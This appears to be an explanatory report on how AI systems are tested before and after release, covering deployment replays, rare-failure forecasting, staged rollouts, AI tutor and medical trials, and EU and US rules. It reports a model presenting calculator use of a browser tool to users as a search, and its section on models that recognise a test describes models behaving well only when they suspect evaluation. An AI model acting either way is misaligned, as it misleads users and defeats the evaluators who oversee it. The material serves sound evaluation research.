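A company with many users can test a new model on their past requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. This is an offline test, since no user sees the new reply. But the requests are more realistic than invented ones, and the sample can be very large.

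OpenAI compared its predictions with what happened after release. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, which is good enough for many decisions. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the live system.

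The method also assumes that people will ask the new model for the same things they asked the old one, which is less likely if the new model can do much more. The rule of three still applies. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that a million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

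A test can help predict failures even when none occurs. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 is more likely to fail than one that refuses it 999,999 times in a million, although both will probably refuse when asked once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in probability to estimate how likely the worst requests are to cause a failure in a much larger deployment.

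They start by estimating, for each test request, the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They then plot these against the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the requests, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer requests. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by the same number. In this invented example, that number is 0.75:

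| How rare the request is | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen no harmful answer. According to the forecast, a deployment with 100,000 requests will probably include some that produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time, and a determined user could keep repeating such a request.

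Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, among other things. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. Going from a million requests to a billion would be a similar jump, but a forecast at that scale would be hard to check in advance.

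The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the measured points and the test requests are of the same kinds as those in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, report a case where these conditions failed. They used real users' messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

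If the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of request, the fitted line describes only the ordinary requests, and fitting it more carefully will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models so that their worst cases became easier to forecast, which cut the squared error of the forecast on the toxic messages by a factor of about three. This training needs examples of the rare requests, so it cannot prepare a model for kinds that nobody has thought of.

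### Widening in steps

All these shortcuts depend on assumptions that only wider use can fully test. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for driverless cars, with safety rules that regulators revise at scheduled reviews as evidence accumulates. A staged release can work the same way, and the rule of three helps decide how large each step should be.

After n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the next N uses should produce no more than about 3N/n failures on average. If each step has ten times as many uses as the last, that bound is 30 failures per step, whether the step has 10,000 uses or ten million. If each step has only twice as many, the bound is 6, but the rollout takes longer. Going from 1,000 uses to a billion takes six tenfold steps or about 20 doublings, which at two weeks per step is 12 weeks or 40.

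The developer should set the limits before the first step, including how many failures will stop the next step. For example, it might plan to make each step ten times larger than the last and accept up to 30 failures in each. If a step of 10,000 uses produces one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 10,000, so the next step should have about 64,000 uses instead of 100,000.

This calculation holds only if later users resemble earlier ones, which is often untrue when a developer starts with experts. Somebody must also notice the failures before the next step begins, and a two-week step is too short to reveal a harm that takes six months to appear. If a single failure would be a disaster, neither a bound of 6 nor one of 30 is acceptable, and the developer needs other evidence before the first step.

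## Whether trial results hold after release

Even if the insurer's pilot succeeds, its results may not hold once all 40 handlers have the tool. The ten who tried it first may have been keener than the other 30, and they knew that managers were timing them. The supplier may have replaced the underlying model since the pilot. A region that was not in the pilot may send in worse photographs. A larger pilot under the same conditions would have measured the tool more precisely, but it would not have shown how the tool works after these changes.

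### Three tutors and how students used them

Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them solutions. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant that the University of Maryland had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

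The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Struggling students at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One term |
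| How students met the tutor | Teachers built maths lessons around it | It was one click away during daily remedial maths sessions | It was an optional extra on the course website |
| Actual use | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | The median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days | About 15% used it at all |
| Effect | +0.26 SD on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year on a maths test | −0.37 SD on final grades, among sections of the same course |

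In Sierra Leone, teachers set the aims of each lesson, put students in pairs to work with Gemini and then led a class discussion. Students were mainly trying to get a direct answer in only 5% of the conversations.

The Tennessee students had a teacher, a fixed time and free software, but it was up to them to ask the AI tutor for help. They messaged it in only 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about the same as those from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor.

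At Maryland, 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Instructors could set the assistant to guide students towards an answer, but only two had that setting on at the end of the term.

The Maryland result is hard to interpret. Bartanen (2026) objects in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that a tool so few students used should have had almost no effect on average. The estimated fall in grades was 0.29 SD across all courses. If all of it came from the 15% of students who used the assistant, they would have lost about 1.9 SD on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. That isn't believable when about 40% of them opened it only once. The assistant could have affected other students if instructors changed how they taught.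 But the trial randomised only 30 instructors, so chance differences in teaching or marking may explain much of the result.

The university had asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. In October 2026 it still had not offered it to them all, and its provost said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). Waiting seems reasonable, since most of the students who had the assistant didn't use it and so will hardly miss it.

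Another university trial had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed the use of AI for their own classes. The researchers mostly measured learning in supervised paper exams, where students could not use AI. A university that buys an AI tutor because of this result, but only links to it from course websites, is repeating the Maryland trial instead.

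Getting people to use a tool more doesn't always improve results. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in American elementary schools in which human tutors got children to use a reading platform more but did not improve their reading.

A fall in use after release can eliminate most of the benefit found in a trial. Researchers in the Sierra Leone trial estimated that completing 12 hours with Gemini raised a student's score by 0.38 SD. They had expected much lower use, because voluntary take-up of new educational tools often stays around 5%. If a government gave Gemini to every school without the training and lesson plans, and only 5% of students reached 12 hours, the average gain would be about 0.02 SD, assuming those students benefited as much as in the trial and the others gained nothing.

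### Volunteers

Volunteers tend to use a tool more than the people who get it later. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. But they may have been more motivated, in which case they would have scored higher even without Goblins.

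Random assignment solves only part of this problem. If the insurer asks for volunteers and gives the tool to some of them at random, it can fairly compare volunteers with and without the tool, but it learns nothing about the handlers who did not volunteer. Companies in regulatory sandboxes are also volunteers. The insurer can avoid this problem by selecting whole offices at random, as its randomised trial does. If it has to rely on volunteers, it should at least record how many people declined and why.

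A trial's results for its most active participants may overstate the average gain after release. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises a gain of 0.14 SD from the Tennessee trial, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation in the second year. He is right that this is the better estimate for a student who stays all year. A school district deciding whether to pay for the programme should expect an average gain closer to 0.06 or 0.08 SD, because those figures cover everyone assigned to it, including students who left because their maths had improved.

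### Novelty and practice

People may use a new tool eagerly because it is new, and lose interest after a few weeks. In Sierra Leone, teachers said that students rushed to class for the Gemini lessons and asked for more time. An eight-week trial can't show whether students would still be as eager after a year. Google and Fab AI accept that measuring sustained effects will take longer studies, but argue that schools are choosing AI tools now and need some evidence quickly.

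A single average can hide a decline. Suppose the insurer's two-month pilot produces these results, with adoption at 3.5 minutes or less:

| Weeks | Staff minutes per claim |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3.2 |
| 3–4 | 3.4 |
| 5–6 | 3.6 |
| 7–8 | 3.7 |
| Average | 3.475 |

The tool passes, although it has failed the standard for the last four weeks and is still getting worse. The insurer would do better to apply the exit criterion to the second month alone, or to extend the pilot until the figures settle. The insurer should choose before the pilot starts, since otherwise it could pick whichever period suits it.

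Results can also improve with time. In Tennessee, most of the gains came in the second year, when students practised more and schools ran the sessions better. A one-term trial would have made the programme look worse than it was. In a related trial in India, without an AI tutor, staff protected weekly practice time and supervised classes using Khan Academy. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports that practice rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. Both trials suggest that a school's routines can matter more than how new the software is.

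### Being observed

People may work harder or follow instructions more closely when they know somebody is watching. Researchers often call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where managers ran experiments on working conditions in the 1920s and 1930s.

A comparison group helps if researchers observe both groups equally. In Sierra Leone, teachers with and without Gemini received the same training, and an outside organisation tested all the students. But the researchers also recorded every conversation with Gemini, so the classes that used it may have stayed on task partly because they knew they were being recorded.

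When people use AI tools, being observed probably has its largest effect on how carefully they check the output. Handlers in the insurer's pilot know that managers will count their corrections, so they read each answer carefully. A year later, after hundreds of correct answers in a row, they may just click "accept". The extra rework could then take more time than the quicker checking saves, as with the letter-writing tool, and a pilot in which everybody checks carefully would not show this.

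The insurer can look for such changes by keeping a small comparison group after release. If it continues to send a random 5% of claims to handlers without the tool's answer, it will have about 1,300 such claims after six months. That is usually enough to detect a difference of just over two percentage points in the share of claims sent to the wrong queue. The comparison becomes less fair over the years if handlers get out of practice at sorting claims themselves. The tool would then seem to be improving only because handlers had become worse at sorting without it.

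### A different setting

A tool that works in one place may fail in another because the equipment is different. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes software that screens for eye damage from diabetes. On stored images it was as accurate as a specialist. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting made it reject images, and slow internet connections made it time out, which disrupted the nurses' work.

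What students would have without the tool also differs from place to place. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, particularly in rural areas, so a tutor may add more there than in a well-staffed school. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier practice software had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. In Tennessee, many students in the comparison group already used other practice software. Students in the Maryland trial all had access to private AI tools, so the trial measured only the effect of adding the university's assistant to those tools.

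This baseline can change even if the tool and its users do not. Suppose the claims tool sorts 96% of claims correctly and the handlers alone sort 92% correctly. If the insurer then introduces a better claim form and the handlers reach 95% without help, the tool's advantage falls from four percentage points to one. The pilot result would still be correct for the old form, but it would overstate what the insurer now gains from the tool.

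### A different version

Trials usually last longer than the time between model updates. The Sierra Leone trial ran from 6 October to 5 December 2025, and Google released a new model on 18 November. Students therefore used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. The researchers allowed this because they wanted to study the tutor as an ordinary school would use it. The change made the trial more realistic, but the results can't show how much either model contributed.

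Khanmigo also changed. At first, students in the trial had to click an icon to open it. Khan Academy made it open by default on 29 January 2026, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how much students used it. After the trial, Khan Academy redesigned its website so that the tutor takes part throughout practice, because students weren't seeking its help on their own. The redesign addresses the problem the trial found, but schools now get a version the trial did not test.

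A change of version can matter more when a trial finds no effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices working in a real laboratory and randomly gave some of them access to AI models. The concern was that AI might help beginners acquire skills they could use to do harm. Access made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had been short or had involved no more than ten people, so this trial provided much better evidence.

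The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers had already replaced some of them when the results came out in February 2026. Findings that a model is too weak to help a novice do something dangerous go out of date sooner than most, because a more capable successor may be able to help. If a tutor helps students, a more capable successor will often help them too, although somebody should check. Developers could compare new models with the tested ones on cheaper offline tests, and repeat the laboratory trial when the difference in performance becomes large.

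#### The version people actually use

Even on the same day, testers and the public may be using different systems. A chatbot consists of a model plus instructions, search tools, safeguards and settings, such as how much computing the model uses for each answer. Developers can use the model through a programming interface, where some of these parts may be missing or different.

A dispute over chatbots' election answers shows the problem. Before the American midterms of November 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. The error rate on voting questions was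 about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The objection was reasonable, because ordinary voters use the website or the app. The nonprofit responded appropriately, saying that it got comparable results on the website. Testers who use a developer interface to save time could routinely repeat a sample of their questions, perhaps 200, in the public product.

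Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers, so the figure of one in four describes Copilot in October and perhaps not on election day. Publishing test results can make them out of date, because the developer may then fix the faults.

Zhou recommends that organisations building on another company's model monitor it continuously and run regression tests, which repeat the same set of questions after each change. The insurer can also ask its supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of updates. These give the insurer time to test a replacement, though suppliers eventually withdraw old versions.

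### Trials that continue as the model changes

Some researchers want trials to allow for updates instead of trying to prevent them. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) describe the usual approach in medicine as linear, meaning that developers train a model, freeze it, test it and then deploy it. They argue that this suits language models badly because hospitals may change the model, its instructions or the way staff use it at any time. The linear approach is also slow. One review found only 41 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine worldwide by 2022, and another count reached 86 by 2024.

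Under a proposed alternative called "dynamic deployment", the system keeps changing during the trial. The hospital continuously measures outcomes such as readmissions within 30 days and the time doctors spend on each note. It uses the results to retrain the model, switch to a new one, change the screen that doctors see or give staff more training. The trial evaluates the whole arrangement, including the people and the procedure for making changes.

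There is a precedent in drug research, where for more than 30 years some early trials have used each patient's response to update the rule that sets the next patient's dose. But those trials change only the dose of one drug, while a hospital that switches models partway through a trial is introducing a new treatment.

An average over several versions of an AI system can be misleading. Suppose an insurer runs a six-month trial of a tool that helps handlers send claims to the right queue. Handlers without the tool send 8% of claims to the wrong queue throughout. With the tool, the rate is 5% for the first five months and 11% in the last month, after an update. The average with the tool is 6%, so the trial as a whole is a success, but the version the insurer ends up with is worse than no tool. The insurer should compare each version with the handlers who worked without the tool in the same weeks.

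Patients are at risk if a hospital installs an untested update. The review *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* raises this as an ethical problem with retraining a model during a trial. A hospital could first run each new version for a week or two without letting it affect anyone's care, although this would still miss some faults.

Rosenthal and colleagues expect their approach to bring less benefit for predictable tasks, such as reading medical images, and think the risks may be too great for surgical robots or systems that work without human supervision. Hospitals would also have to pay for the monitoring, and many couldn't retrain the leading models because the suppliers don't allow it.

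#### Testing each version without starting again

Splitting a trial between versions leaves fewer people to test each one. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. It added new models as they became available and tested 13 AI tutors. Among the 285 students who started with the highest maths scores, those tutored by Gemini 3.5 Flash improved the most on average. But with only about 22 students per tutor, the differences between the tutors could easily have been due to chance.

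*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes saving effort by reusing results from an earlier trial when a new model often gives the same output as the old one. Suppose 4,000 patients in the earlier trial received care guided by a model, and the new version would have given the same output for 3,600 of them. If their doctors would also have treated them the same way, their outcomes would have been the same with the new version. Researchers can then reuse those 3,600 results and concentrate on patients like the other 400.

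The method depends on doctors acting the same way when the old and new versions give identical output. They may not if they trust the new version more or see its advice on a different screen. The patients and the way of measuring outcomes must also be comparable, and the proposal includes a checklist for these conditions.

Evaluators also have to separate changes in the model from changes in the test. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) warns that an easier test set can make an updated medical device look better than it is. It proposes measuring separately what a model has learned from an update, how much it could gain by adapting to new data, and how much it has retained from before. Here is a simplified example, in which a hospital buys new scanners and the maker retrains its model:

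| | Images from the old scanners | Images from the new scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% correct | 80% correct |
| New version | 84% correct | 88% correct |

The update raised accuracy on images from the new scanners by eight percentage points and lowered it on images from the old scanners by six. The hospital should therefore install it, but a neighbouring hospital that still has the old scanners should not. If the maker reported only the latest test of each version, accuracy would seem to have fallen from 90% to 88%.

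Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad version will eventually pass. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad version, and a developer submits 12 bad versions, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a method for limiting this risk in AI systems that analyse data and decide whether an effect is real. The method freezes each update before generating the data that will test it, so nobody can tune the update to the test. It also limits the total chance of ever approving an invalid version. A simple way to set such a limit is to allow the first version a 2.5% chance of passing wrongly, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625% and so on, which never adds up to more than 5%. Later versions then face stricter tests, which need more data. This is practical when a computer can generate the data,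 but much less so when each case is a patient.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical device manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Rosenthal and colleagues call the FDA's guidance on these plans an important step towards their own proposal.

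For example, the maker of the infant kidney model could plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The plan might set an exit criterion in advance for any new version, which would have to detect at least 95% of blocked kidneys and correctly clear at least 50% of the others on a fixed set of scans. Using the model for adults would be outside the plan and need a new application.

This should give manufacturers less reason to leave a known fault in place to avoid paperwork, and it makes them commit to a standard before they see the results. But the plan can miss faults that its tests don't cover. If the tests used only stored scans in the old file format, the kidney model that failed on the hospital's new scans would have passed. Adding a short silent trial to the plan would catch that kind of fault, though not a change in how doctors respond to the advice.

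Plans of this kind work best for narrow changes that a manufacturer can foresee and control. A company whose device relies on another firm's language model may not know how the next version will differ. It could still choose the tests in advance and keep the old version until the new one passes, if its contract gives it enough time.

### Models that recognise a test

A system can behave differently after release because somebody changed it after the trial. A language model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. The reasoning some models write before answering includes remarks that a scenario looks artificial or that somebody may be evaluating them.

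The problem is most serious for staged scenarios, in which testers invent a situation to see whether a model will misbehave. They might give it access to a fake company's email and an opportunity to deceive its supervisor. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of such situations if it believed they were real. Testers run 1,000 scenarios, and the model recognises 600 as tests and behaves well in all of them. It misbehaves in 40 of the other 400, so the measured rate is 4%.

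Testers can read the model's reasoning and discard the scenarios it identifies as tests, but this corrects only part of the error. If the reasoning includes this suspicion in half of the 600 cases, 700 scenarios remain, and the rate among them is still only 5.7%. Recognition can also raise the measured rate, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play the villain if the story seems to call for one.

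If a model says it is being tested, that doesn't prove the belief changed its behavior. To find out, testers need to compare its behavior on the same task with and without signs of a test, such as implausible names or an overly convenient opportunity for wrongdoing.

Testers can also build tests from real use. OpenAI's replays of past conversations contain fewer signs of a test than invented scenarios do, because real people wrote the requests. This is harder for agents, because testers must also imitate the websites and files an agent would use, and an odd response from one of them can reveal the test. Past conversations also contain few of the rare opportunities for dangerous behavior that staged scenarios are meant to create. Testers could add such an opportunity to a record of real work, which would look more natural than a wholly invented case, but the model might still recognize it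 as a test.

Test recognition weakens some kinds of trial evidence more than others. The kidney model and similar prediction software have no concept of a test. A language model that sorts claims could recognise one in principle, but in a silent trial it receives the same claims, in the same form, as in live use. Nothing in a claim shows that the model's answer will be stored and not acted on. Canary releases and randomised trials also give it no sign of a test, because the work is real. An agent in a silent trial has more clues, since it may notice that nobody answers its emails or that its payments never go through.

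This is another reason for the insurer to run each new version silently before switching to it. At 1,000 claims a week, a two-week silent run tests the exact version it is about to use on 2,000 claims from current customers in current file formats. The run will not show how handlers will react to the new answers, so the insurer still needs a canary release. It also needs its supplier's staged tests, because the run is unlikely to include a situation that would lead a model to deceive anyone.

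## Whether trials should be required by law

EU law does not require the insurer to test its tool before using it, because the AI Act does not treat sorting household claims as high-risk. The insurer runs trials because a bad tool would cost it money. Other companies may lose much less from a failure than the people it hurts. Governments respond by permitting trials under set conditions, asking developers to run them, or requiring them before a system can be sold or used on the road.

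### Permission: testing in real-world conditions

A start-up whose software ranks job applicants needs permission to test it on real vacancies before putting it on the EU market. It can apply to join a regulatory sandbox or test the software outside one under Article 60 of the EU AI Act. Article 60 covers the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and the 2026 amendments extended it to AI in some products that already have their own safety laws.

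The start-up first writes a real-world testing plan, which sets out the test's aims, method, place, participants, duration and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. In countries whose law does not recognise approval by silence, the start-up has to wait for authorisation.

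The test must also meet other conditions:

| Condition | What it means for the hiring start-up |
|---|---|
| Registration | It enters the test in an EU database under a unique number |
| Consent | Applicants agree after learning what the test involves, and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason |
| Reversibility | Recruiters must be able to ignore a ranking and undo its effects |
| Time limit | Six months at most, plus one extension of up to six months |
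| Oversight | Qualified people at the start-up and the employer watch over the test, and the authority may inspect without warning |
| Serious incidents | The start-up reports them, and suspends or ends the test if it cannot reduce the harm at once |
| Liability | The start-up answers for any damage under ordinary law |

To extend the test, the start-up only has to notify the authority beforehand and explain why it needs more time. Police forces have some exceptions. They register tests in a non-public part of the database, and may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Tests without consent must not harm the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterwards.

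Treating an authority's silence as approval protects companies from long delays, but it also means an overloaded authority can approve a plan that nobody there has read. Unannounced inspections can make up for this only if the authority has inspectors available.

The consent rule is fair to applicants but makes the results harder to interpret, because the trial includes only volunteers. Applicants who expect the software to rank them badly have a good reason to refuse, and they are the people whose treatment the start-up most needs to understand. The start-up can partly correct for this by comparing the applicants who agreed with those who refused, using whatever information it may lawfully keep about both.

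The trial may also end before the start-up has enough data. Suppose the software shortlists 30% of majority applicants, and the start-up wants to detect a rate of 28.5% or less among equally qualified minority applicants. It would need about 14,400 applicants in each group by the usual formula, more than most employers receive in a year. The start-up would have to test with several employers at once, which the article allows, or settle for detecting only larger differences.

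The testing plan, like a sandbox plan, does not have to include an exit criterion. The start-up must tell the authority the final outcome, but it can sell the software whatever the outcome, provided that it meets the Act's other requirements.

The amendments also added Article 60a to the EU AI Act. It covers AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. Member states can choose whether to allow real-world tests of these products. A state that allows them must adopt a framework for testing, notify the Commission first and remove practical obstacles, such as difficulty accessing public infrastructure. The company needs an authority's explicit agreement to its test plan and cannot treat a lack of response as approval.

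Most of the other conditions carry over, including consent and the time limit, but the reversibility requirement does not. Keeping it would have ruled out most tests on public roads, since nobody can undo a car's failure to brake. But dropping it removes a protection where a mistake can kill. Consent is a poor substitute, because a passenger can agree to the test but a pedestrian crossing the street cannot. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test, so it is unclear whether the pedestrian counts as one.

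### A request: early access for governments

Neither article covers the most widely discussed trials of 2026, in which government experts examine a new general-purpose model before its release. The United States and Britain have run these trials under agreements with the developers.

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share new models with the US Commerce Department institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release review, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). CAISI's researchers look at risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous behaviour, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. In 2024, the two institutes jointly examined a version of Anthropic's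 Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a report.

Such tests let outsiders with security clearance examine a model while its developer can still change it. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the first American agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

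#### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed a broader request on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, then decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models".

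Officials also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on will qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before even a limited release such as Project Glasswing. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

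Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days. According to The Washington Times (2026), companies worried that the longer window would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, with securing both the shorter window and a voluntary scheme, while others pushed for a compulsory one.

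Whether 30 days is better than 90 depends on how much more a longer test finds. With the figures from the earlier calculation, and if developers act on the results, a test is worth the delay only if it catches at least this share of bad systems:

| Useful life of the system | 30-day test | 90-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 19% | 31% |
| 5 months | 37% | 85% |

Even a very good 90-day test is barely worth holding for a model that a better one will replace within five months. If the model will be useful for 20 months, the longer test needs a catch rate only 12 percentage points higher than the shorter test's to justify the extra time. These figures probably overstate the delay from both tests, because officials can test a model while the developer finishes its own checks.

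#### The framework since August

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the framework by its deadline. The White House did not publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could read it.

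Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training models to pass them, but it also means nobody outside can check whether the questions are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because their staff can handle secret material and take no money from developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes seem worthwhile, and neither would reveal the test questions.

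Critics disagree about whether the scheme is too weak or too strong. Representative Don Beyer complained that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner, who also wrote this article, works for the centre, a think tank with ties to the Democratic Party.

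Conner cites the sequence of events as evidence. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only two companies in one month. OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway. According to The Decoder, the same day it welcomed the executive order, it went further and called for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI. But the government had just taken another company's models off the market, so it could have put pressure on OpenAI without openly threatening it.

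If the pressure is real, developers cannot be sure they are free to refuse, yet they lack what a licensing law would normally give them, such as published standards, written reasons and a right to appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

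In late September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary measure, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

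An audit of controls differs from a trial of a model. An auditor can confirm that a company always follows its testing procedure without learning whether the procedure catches bad systems. To find that out, the auditor would have to compare test results with what happened after release, or slip a model with a known fault into the tests.

### Requirement: no release without evidence

California's rules for driverless cars are a clear example of a compulsory staged trial. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without a driver and a third for deployment, which lets the public use the cars. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

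Stepwise permits let the state move a company back to an earlier stage as well as forward. In October 2023 the department suspended the deployment and driverless testing permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. The department also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, which is a risk with any permit that depends on what the applicant chooses to report.

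A company can earn a permit without proving that its cars are safer than human drivers. RAND's figures imply that a company needs 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. If a state required only 100,000 such miles before granting the next permit, meeting the requirement would rule out only injury rates above about 39 times the human rate. That would still be useful for stopping very bad systems early, but the state would have to monitor each stage for smaller risks and be willing to reverse it.

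Medical devices are regulated more like drugs than most AI systems are, but the law often requires evidence without requiring a new trial. In the EU, manufacturers must support their claims with clinical evidence, although many can use published studies or data from an equivalent device. In the United States, most makers of AI devices show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. This saves time when the devices are alike, but equivalence is weak evidence of how a device will perform in a particular hospital.

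#### Rules for governments' own use

A government can also require trials of the AI systems it uses itself. It needs no power over private companies to do this, and its agencies cannot threaten to move abroad to avoid the requirement.

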